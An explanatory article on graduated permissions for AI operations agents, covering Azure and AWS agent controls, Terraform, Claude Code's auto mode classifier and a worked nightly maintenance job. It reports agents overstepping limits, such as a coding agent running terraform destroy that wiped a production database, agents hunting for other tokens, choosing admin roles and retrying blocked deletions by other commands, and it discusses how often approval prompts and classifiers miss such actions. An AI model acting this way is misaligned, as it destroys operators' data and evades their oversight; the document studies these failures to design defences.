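A company setting up Azure SRE Agent chooses one of two permission levels, Reader or Privileged. It also chooses a run mode for each scheduled task and each response plan (the instructions for handling one kind of incident). In Review mode the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, and in Autonomous mode it acts and then reports. Microsoft stresses that the run mode only controls whether the agent asks first, and that what it can access depends on its permissions.

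The agent can therefore change Azure resources without asking only if it has Privileged access and is in Autonomous mode. If an alert at night calls for a restart and the agent is in Autonomous mode but has only Reader access, it has to ask an administrator to authorise the restart. It then uses the administrator's permissions for that operation, which Microsoft says it does not retain, and returns to its own identity. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* adds that only administrators of the agent can approve actions in Review mode.

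Microsoft says an agent with Privileged access can run any action available in Azure's command-line tool. According to Microsoft's *User roles*, companies set run modes for each plan or task but set permissions on groups of resources. An agent allowed to restart web servers unattended could therefore also have the rights to change databases, and only its own choice of action would limit it to restarts.

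AWS DevOps Agent could not change AWS resources for its first nine months. In December 2025, AWS told customers to avoid giving it any permission to modify or delete. When there is a firewall fault, for example, the agent reads the logs, routes and recent configuration changes, then presents a repair plan for review (Help Net Security, *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents*, 2026). On 25 August 2026 it gained "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly requests. According to AWS's *What's new* (2026), directed actions that create or modify resources are off by default.

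Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature that week. An administrator first registers a role for the agent and switches on agent actions. Takayama found AWS's ready-made policy for that role rather broad, because it permits almost everything except services that manage identities and access. But the agent can do only what both the role and a set of temporary credentials allow. AWS issues those credentials after an operator approves an operation, and they cover only that operation and its resources. Similarly, an agent working for an engineer should get only the permissions that the two share.

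AWS also refuses some operations even if the role allows them and an operator approves. These include deleting resources, changing the boundaries on a role's permissions, and passing a role to another service, which could widen access indirectly.

Takayama tried two of AWS's demonstration faults. In the first, the agent found that a database's firewall was missing a rule and planned a repair, but AWS blocked the repair because the operation wasn't on its list. The second was a missing network route. Takayama pressed "Approve", the agent added the route, and the application recovered. A company that uses the ready-made policy lets AWS decide what goes on the list. If AWS adds firewall changes, the agent can propose and make them without any new decision by the company. The company can prevent that by writing its own narrower policy.

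In December, AWS's *Document history* (2026) added pages on running a repair plan one stage at a time and rolling back its changes.

### Five stages of trust

Neither company describes a complete set of stages. Microsoft recommends starting in Review mode and moving to Autonomous once the customer is confident in the pattern. It considers Autonomous suitable for non-production systems and trusted recurring tasks. AWS provides the fixed list of operations. The five stages below are inferred from both products and use the shop's slow checkout as an example.

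| Stage | What the agent may do | What its credential allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Find the slow query | Reading logs and query statistics |
| 2. Propose | Write the command that adds the index, for an engineer to review and run | The same, plus writing to a branch of the code |
| 3. Make reversible changes in staging | Add the index, time the query, remove the index | Changing the staging table |
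| 4. Make listed changes in production | Add the index after an engineer approves | Calling one prepared procedure that adds an index |
| 5. Act unattended | Add the index with nobody approving | The same as stage 4 |

The last step removes the approval requirement and should add no permissions. An agent can be at different stages for different tasks. It might restart web servers without approval but only propose changes to the database, and deletions may always require approval.

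AWS has published an example of the second stage. When DevOps Agent finishes a repair plan, Kiro turns it into a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. A person reviews the pull request, and approval starts the deployment. Neither agent needs a credential that can change production. The company still has to check its build system, because many build systems automatically run the code on a new branch. If that build holds production credentials, an agent that can only propose code can still use them.

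### Plan before apply

Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud infrastructure, has separate commands for proposing and making a change. Engineers write text files describing the servers, networks and databases they want. Terraform keeps a record of what it has built, called the state file. `terraform plan` compares the engineers' description with the state file and the real systems, then lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. `terraform apply` makes the changes.

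Suppose the agent in the shop proposes moving the database to a bigger machine. The plan would include these lines:

```text
  # aws_db_instance.orders will be updated in-place
  ~ instance_class = "db.m6g.large" -> "db.m6g.xlarge"

Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

If the agent had also turned on disk encryption, the edit would have looked equally harmless in the text files. But Terraform can make that change only by deleting the database and creating a new one, so the last line of the plan would read "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". A reviewer can see the danger there without knowing how AWS handles encryption. Ordinary software can also check each plan and send any that destroys something to a person.

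The reviewer has to approve the same plan that later runs. By default, `terraform apply` creates a new plan and asks for confirmation, which the `-auto-approve` option skips. Saving the plan to a file and applying that file is safer, because Terraform then makes only the changes in the file and rejects it if the state has changed since the plan was saved.

This also allows the use of two credentials, which fits Thakker's advice to separate proposing a change from applying it. The agent can produce the plan with a read-only credential, and a separate process with write access can apply plans that someone has approved. Read access still needs care because state files often contain passwords.

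A Terraform plan is only as accurate as the state file. If the file is missing, Terraform proposes to build everything again. If it's the wrong file, `terraform destroy` deletes the wrong systems.

### DataTalks.Club: a destroy command with the wrong state file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that teaches data skills through standalone online courses. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he put the new site in the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

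He let the agent run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`, and noticed that Terraform was creating many resources that should already have existed. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had started to build everything again. He stopped the apply partway and told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.

While the agent worked, Grigorev copied over the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the duplicates with the original systems. He didn't notice that the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then said it would remove the duplicates with `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created them and this would be cleaner. That sounded logical to Grigorev, so he didn't stop it. But the state file now listed the course platform, so Terraform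 destroyed the platform.

The database, network, load balancers and server cluster were gone, along with all the automatic backups Grigorev could see. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. Grigorev upgraded to a more expensive support plan, which adds about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS staff then found a backup he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

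Fortune attributes the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but not why the cleanup hit production. `terraform destroy` became dangerous when the old state file, which correctly recorded production, was restored. Without that file, the command would probably have removed only the duplicates.

Grigorev approved what happened in the sense that he watched the agent, read its reason and let it continue. But that reason was a sentence about duplicates, and it didn't list what Terraform would delete. Running `terraform plan -destroy` would have listed those resources, including the course database.

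He has since changed a good deal:

- Agents no longer run Terraform commands or write files. He reviews each plan and runs the commands himself.
- AWS and Terraform both now refuse to delete the database until someone switches the protection off.
- He keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, some of them in separate storage that preserves earlier versions.
- Every night, AWS restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a test query on it.
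- The state file is in shared storage, so a new computer cannot be without it.

Sharing the state file prevents the first mistake but not the last one, because `terraform destroy` will now have the record of production whichever computer it runs on. Deletion protection would have saved the database, unless the agent had switched it off, which its credentials might have allowed. Grigorev says he is still considering separate AWS accounts for development and production. If the new site had been in its own account from the start, and the agent had held credentials only for that account, the agent could not have reached the course platform. The summary of his later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, makes the same point, that boundaries on access matter more than blocking each dangerous command.

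### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has made 300 changes without a failure, and its owner wants to stop approving each change. An agent that fails once in every 1,000 changes would usually have the same record, so the record does not show that the failure rate is zero.

If the agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record is the one at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

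(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound is 1%.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Average failures in five days at that rate, with 40 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 |

An agent that takes 40 actions a day completes 300 clean runs in less than eight days. Even with that record, it could still fail twice every five days on average. The true failure rate may well be much lower, but 300 runs are too few to establish that.

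Two failures are acceptable if each only causes a needless restart. For an action that could destroy a database, an owner might want evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. That takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, or two years at 40 runs a day. No company will collect that much evidence for deletions, so it makes sense to leave them to people, as AWS does.

The calculation also makes the agent look better than it is, because real runs aren't independent. If 290 of the 300 were the same restart after the same alert, the owner has learned a lot about that restart and little about anything else. Failures also cluster, because some models overreach far more often once their tools return errors, as in the ToolPrivBench rerun. Somebody also has to check each run, because one that restarts the right service but leaves a debugging port open will count as a success until someone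 looks at the ports.

### Why proposals are better evidence than reading

Three hundred clean investigations say little about how an agent will behave with write access. An agent that reads the wrong server's log wastes a few minutes, and nobody records a failure. If it confuses staging with production in the same way when it can write, it may take down the shop. Reading also never requires the agent to decide how much to change, or whether it can undo the change. (Reading can do harm of its own by leaking data, which is a separate thing to count.)

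A proposed change contains those decisions. It names the operation, the target and the environment, and a reviewer can judge each before anything runs. An owner could record whether the engineer ran each proposal as written, corrected it or rejected it, and count every wrong target or environment as a failure. If 300 proposals produced no failures, the upper bound on the rate of such mistakes would be 1%, counting only the mistakes that reviewers read carefully enough to notice.

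Proposals don't show what the agent does after a command fails, since it hasn't run any. The agent that destroyed the course platform switched methods when its first one couldn't finish the cleanup. The staging stage exists so that the owner can cause errors deliberately and see whether the agent retries, stops or does something more drastic. The results may not carry over completely to production, because agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, as the joint guidance from six cyber agencies warns.

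When the model changes, the count of clean runs has to start again, because the earlier runs came from a different system. The model can change without anyone deciding to replace the agent. Since July 2026, users of AWS DevOps Agent have been able to choose a faster or a more capable model for each chat, so a log of clean chats may mix several models. Changing the agent's instructions or tools can matter as much as changing its model.

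An agent's record on one kind of task doesn't show how well it will do another. Microsoft presents it as an advantage that its agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart one day and a larger machine the next. A hundred successful restarts don't show that the agent picks the right machine size, so an owner who has approved unattended restarts should make sure the credential doesn't allow resizing.

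AI laboratories release new models every few months, so starting from scratch with each one would be slow. A company that keeps records of its old incidents can have the new model propose repairs for them, then compare the proposals with the repairs that worked. This could produce 300 proposals in a day or two, though they'd be weaker evidence if the model can see how each incident ended. AWS added a way to replay past investigations in November 2026.

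### What six cyber agencies recommend

The main official advice on such agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with two US agencies and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the US agencies, announced it on 1 May.

The guidance treats privilege as a central risk. In one of its scenarios, a company gives its purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews that access only at deployment. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent gains the same access and can approve payments that look legitimate in the logs. The agencies want systems to check permissions at every request, not only when the agent starts. They also recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions at the moment of use and banning agents from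 changing their own privileges.

They recommend deploying the agent in phases, with gradually increasing access and autonomy, and evaluating it continuously to decide when to expand its scope or reduce it after failures. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Their examples of such actions are system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. Requests to delete logs should also wait for a person's approval.

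The document does not say how long each phase should last or how many clean runs justify moving to the next. It is stricter than either product in saying that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that lets an agent repair production goes beyond that limit, even if it follows all the other advice. The agencies recommend this limit for now, until security practices and standards mature.

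### When to move an agent back

An owner should write down the conditions for reducing access before widening it, because after a mistake people are busy and somebody will argue that it was a special case. Reasonable conditions for moving an agent back at least one stage include:

- It changed something outside the approved target or environment, even if nothing broke.
- It used a credential that nobody had given it for the task.
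- It switched off a protection, or looked for a way around a refusal.
- Its report of what it did differs from the system's logs.
- An attempt to undo one of its changes failed.
- The logs or alerts that would reveal a mistake have stopped working.

The last of these isn't the agent's fault, but without logs nobody can tell whether a run was clean.

The joint guidance recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions as soon as unexpected behaviour appears. According to MarketBeat, Delta Air Lines has built a similar control, a gateway that can block all traffic to one of the airline's agents within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold.

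When an owner moves an agent back to an earlier stage after a serious failure, they should remove access rights as well as require the agent to ask for approval. Switching Azure SRE Agent from Autonomous to Review adds the approval step, but if the agent keeps Privileged access, it still holds the same rights.

One failure also increases the number of runs needed to show that an agent is reliable. With one failure in n runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, or 1.6% after 300 runs. Bringing it back to 1% would take about 475 runs in total, with no second failure. If the owner fixes the cause by changing the agent, the count starts again from zero.

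### Whether read-only agents help during an outage

This caution can prolong an outage, which costs money by the minute, because an agent that can only read has to wait for a person to make the repair. If that person is asleep, customers may see an error page for another quarter of an hour after the agent has found the answer.

Amazon's own claims suggest that diagnosis accounts for most of the time saved. In March 2026, an AWS vice president said that DevOps Agent made resolving incidents three to five times faster, according to Help Net Security's *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps* (2026), even though the agent couldn't change AWS resources until August. When AWS launched the agent, it said the agent could find the source of a complex fault in 15 minutes, where senior engineers might need hours, as reported in The Hans India's *AWS Unveils DevOps Agent*. AWS sells the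 agent, and neither report explains how it measured these figures.

Whether the objection holds depends on the fault. Suppose an engineer needs 15 minutes to get to a keyboard at night and 5 minutes to check and make a repair, while an agent starts as soon as the alert arrives and needs 1 minute to make the repair. An unfamiliar fault takes the engineer an hour to diagnose and the agent 15 minutes. A familiar one, such as a full disk, takes either of them 2 minutes to diagnose.

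| | No agent | Agent that only reads | Agent that also repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar fault | 80 minutes | 20 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Familiar fault | 22 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 minutes |

For the unfamiliar fault, read access saves an hour and write access saves another four minutes. The agent is also most likely to misdiagnose this kind of fault, and the engineer could lose some of that hour to a confident wrong diagnosis. For the familiar fault, read access saves almost nothing and write access saves 17 minutes, so the objection holds for familiar faults.

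Familiar faults are also the easiest to prepare for. Because they recur, the agent can build a track record on them in a reasonable time, and someone can write a narrow, reversible repair in advance. A company that wants faster recovery at night can start with its three or four most common alerts and take only the repairs for those alerts through the stages.

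## Claude Code: human approval, automatic checks and unattended runs

At the last stage of trust, a company removes the approval step. How much safety it gives up depends on how carefully people were checking the agent's actions. The largest published figures on this come from Anthropic. In manual mode, its coding agent Claude Code asks the user before most commands and file edits.

### How people answer permission prompts

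Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. By August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users approve requests carelessly. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to say no. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the design.

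Users started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off, according to the August post. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than the others, perhaps because they used agents more.

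Even an attentive user can struggle to judge an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script it runs could contain anything.

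*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than from growing trust. An owner deciding whether to widen an agent's access should therefore give little weight to a long list of approved commands.

### The test with planted commands

Anthropic also ran an experiment, hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%). Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

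Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. About one in ten would have got past both.

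Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. The drop could reflect fatigue or differences between the two groups. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor decided when to show the command. If the vendor went by elapsed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would mostly have been those who clicked fastest.

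The testers also weren't guarding their own systems, and a wrong approval had no consequences for them. An engineer repairing a live shop has more reason to read the prompt, so that engineer's figure is probably higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be far higher to match auto mode.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. In its example, someone who sees five requests reads each one, but by the three-hundredth a reviewer approves a malicious action without noticing. Asking less often should help, but even the testers who had seen few prompts missed about five in six dangerous commands. The prompt also has to make the danger visible, for instance by showing whether the action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests.

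### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a check by a second language model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules and allows tools that only read or search. It sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them in version control, which keeps earlier versions.
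3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the second model, called the classifier. In its first stage, the classifier gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve something, and removes tool output because it could contain planted instructions. Without this information, the classifier cannot check where the agent got a detail. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether that ID came from a list of the user's jobs or from a guess.

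Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch mistakes its own agents had made at work. They had deleted shared branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. After a login error, one agent searched configuration files for other tokens. Another retried a failed deployment with an option that skips the safety checks.

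In August, Anthropic added three actions that auto mode had stopped inside the company:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public site.
- Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
- Asked to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

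Several of these agents overstepped just after something failed, which is when the models in ToolPrivBench were most likely to use a broad tool.

### What auto mode misses

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
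| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, and it can release them. This cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through.

With only 52 cases, the 17% is imprecise. It corresponds to about nine misses. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a percentage, gives the 95% interval as

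(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from 9% to 30%, so auto mode might miss as few as one overreaching action in eleven or as many as three in ten. The same formula gives a narrower interval for false alarms, 0.3–0.5%, because there were 10,000 cases.

The interval doesn't account for how Anthropic found the 52 cases. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed.

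In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history. The classifier is therefore weakest on the vague requests that also caused the most trouble in UnderspecBench.

### What happens after repeated blocks

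When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not try to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops relying on the classifier and asks the user.

If no user is present, Claude Code cannot ask for approval. In March, it ended the process in that case. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation as of November 2026, it now leaves the blocked action undone and keeps working.

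This keeps a few false alarms from ending an overnight job, but it also lets an agent keep trying after a block. If the classifier misses 17% of overreaching actions and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. For 20 attempts it is 98%. These figures are probably too high, because the classifier would often give the same verdict on repeated attempts at the same action. Still, a company that runs agents at night should have its own software end the run after the classifier blocks a few actions.

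### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic examined sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded how much harm each session contained, with serious harm meaning something like deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

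These percentages are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10 seriously harmful sessions, and the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions in total. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of seriously harmful sessions was the same. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions behind either percentage, and it used only accounts that had agreed to share their data.

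Users also choose the mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual approval is the better safeguard.

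### Independent tests and criticism

Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains when agents work longer without interruption, so independent tests matter. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the version of auto mode available in spring 2026 on 128 deliberately ambiguous DevOps requests. The tasks were to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services and clean up stored files. In each, the resources the agent was allowed to change sat next to similar ones it had to leave alone.

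The agent attempted 253 changes, 142 of them unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe changes, or 81.0%. The classifier did not check 51 of these because they were file edits inside the project folder. It allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe changes it checked, or 70.3%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe changes it checked.

Ji and colleagues say their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks deliberately test the boundary of what the user authorised. Auto mode may also have improved since. The gap for file edits exists partly because the test environment represented storage with a file in the project folder, so the agent could "delete" stored objects by editing that file. Such an edit wouldn't touch a real company's storage, but many companies deploy changes to configuration files automatically, so an edit inside the project can still change production.

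With auto mode, the agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 38 when nothing checked its actions. The gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the number rose from 14 to 19 of 32. Ji and colleagues attribute this to auto mode's classifier blocking unauthorised restarts, but by their count it blocked only one unsafe action in those tasks, and the difference could be due to chance.

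Anthropic also commissioned outside firms to run adversarial tests, and auto mode stopped most or all of the attacks. However, Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation.

Pik (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode*, accepts that the classifier is better than a tired person. He objects that it may judge the same action differently on another try, and that it leaves no record of what agents did across a company. He recommends adding fixed rules and activity logs. Pik's employer, Backslash Security, sells such controls, but his point still holds.

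Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though people caught so little in its experiment. The advice makes sense if the person reviews a few important changes with time to think, and doesn't have to find them among hundreds of routine prompts.

### Which actions should wait for a person

In an unattended run, nobody can answer an approval prompt. The agent can instead write down the proposed action and continue with other work, and a person can decide in the morning. The actions that auto mode blocks by default, which fall into roughly four groups, are a good starting point for deciding which actions should wait for approval.

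| Why the action should wait | Examples from Anthropic's list |
|---|---|
| It is hard to undo | Mass deletion in cloud storage, `terraform destroy`, a force-push |
| It changes what customers use | Production deployments, database migrations, DNS changes |
| It widens someone's access | Granting cloud permissions, opening a tunnel from the internet |
| It weakens a safeguard | Turning off automated tests, merging a change that no person approved |

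The operator should enforce these limits through deny rules and restricted credentials, not just state them in the request. Claude Code treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block the action, but it can lose the instruction when it condenses a long conversation. A deny rule remains in force, but it matches a command as written, so an agent might reach the same result with a different command. The agent's credential should therefore also lack permission for the action.

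Coding is the easiest kind of work to leave an agent to do overnight. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests when it finished at 5 a.m. Nuro's engineers also ban the most dangerous commands.

A person still has to read those pull requests. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026) notes that an approval gate in a release pipeline records who approved each change, but that pressure to release can lead people to approve changes without properly checking them. It also says that only authorised developers should be able to remove or bypass the gate. An agent that can edit the pipeline's settings may be able to remove or bypass it too.

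### Logs and limits for unattended runs

When nobody watches a run, the log is the main way to find out what happened. Microsoft's list of fields covers who acted, with which role, on what and for whom. An unattended run should also record:

- what started it, such as a schedule or the full text of an alert
- the versions of the model, the agent's software and its instructions
- the exact command, and whether a rule or classifier allowed it
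- every refused action, because refusals can reveal a problem before any damage occurs
- the result according to the system that carried out the command
- how to undo the change

The software that runs the commands should write this log, because the agent's own summary may be wrong. It should send each entry to storage that the agent cannot change, before the command runs, so that a crash cannot erase the record. It must also remove passwords and tokens, or someone could steal them from the log. A session recording shows what happened on a server but usually not why the run began.

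A rate limit caps how much an agent can change before someone stops it. The maximum is the number of changes allowed per minute multiplied by the minutes it takes to send an alert and then revoke access. At 10 deletions a minute, with a 3-minute alert and a 2-minute revocation, the agent can make up to 50 deletions. A rate limit doesn't help if a single call can destroy everything. The database, cloud service or credential broker has to enforce the limit, not the agent's own software.

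### Alerts and revocation during a run

Alerts can cause the same fatigue as permission prompts. Suppose an agent takes 200 harmless actions a night and auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of them. If the errors are independent, 55% of nights (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰) will have at least one false alarm. An engineer woken for each one would soon learn to ignore them.

A single blocked action should be recorded for review in the morning. Immediate action should be kept for stronger signs of trouble, such as three blocks in a row, an attempt to use a credential from outside the task, a change to the logging, or a rate limit reached much earlier than usual. An alert should also go out if the log stops receiving entries during a run.

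Software can respond to such signs faster than a person can. It should first revoke the agent's credentials and then stop the agent. Stopping only the agent may leave a command running on a remote server, and revoking a credential often leaves an open session in place. For an agent with its own PostgreSQL role, an administrator's program could run:

```sql
-- Refuse new logins
ALTER ROLE nightly_agent NOLOGIN;

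-- Close the sessions that are already open
SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid)
FROM pg_stat_activity
WHERE usename = 'nightly_agent';
```

PostgreSQL then undoes any transaction the agent hadn't finished but keeps the changes from finished ones. The program needs its own credential, which the agent must not be able to access. A test while a harmless command is running shows how long this takes.

### A nightly maintenance job

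Suppose the online shop wants an agent to maintain its database each night from 02:00 to 03:00. The agent should delete abandoned shopping carts that have expired (about 6,000 a day), look for slow queries and check how full the disk is.

An ordinary script could clear the carts, and if that were the whole job the shop wouldn't need an agent. The agent is useful for investigating whatever looks unusual. The shop's engineers give it these permissions:

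| Action | At night | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read query statistics and disk use | Allowed | Access ends at 03:00 |
| Move expired carts to an archive table | Allowed, through one prepared procedure | 500 carts a call, one call a minute, 10,000 a night |
| Add an index | Proposal only | A person decides in the morning |
| Delete files or tables | Proposal only | The agent's account has no right to delete them |

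The procedure itself checks that each cart has expired and enforces the limits. If its date check were wrong, it could archive at most 10,000 carts in one night, and the shop could restore them because it keeps archived carts for 14 days.

The engineers run Claude Code in its "dontAsk" mode, which refuses any action that would otherwise prompt for approval, unless a rule or another approved check allows it. Anthropic recommends this mode for automated pipelines. It suits this job better than auto mode because the engineers can list the permitted actions in advance. Their list contains the cart procedure and two fixed diagnostic commands. They left out Python and general database clients because allowing either would let the agent run almost anything its account permits.

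One night, the agent moves 5,840 carts in 12 calls. It then finds a slow query and writes a proposal for an index. The disk is 91% full, so at 02:25 the agent tries to delete last year's order exports, which it takes for leftovers. Claude Code refuses, and the log records:

```json
{
  "run": "nightly-0412",
  "time": "02:25:31Z",
  "trigger": "schedule 02:00",
  "agent": "nightly_agent",
  "command": "rm -r /srv/exports/last-year",
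  "decision": "denied: not on the allow list",
  "executed": false
}
```

The agent tries `find` with its delete option, then tries to move the folder. Claude Code refuses both. After the third refusal, the monitoring program disables the agent's database role, closes its sessions and stops the agent. If Claude Code had allowed one of the commands, the operating system would still have refused it, because the agent's account can only read that folder.

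The program then decides whether to wake someone. The agent no longer has any access, so it can do no further harm, and disk usage is growing by about 1% a day. Both problems can wait, so the program leaves a message for the morning. If the disk had been 99% full, the program would have called the engineer on duty.

At nine o'clock, an engineer reviews the two pending decisions. She approves the index, and a separate process with the table owner's rights adds it. She rejects the deletion of the exports because the accountants still need them, and she moves the exports to cheaper storage herself.
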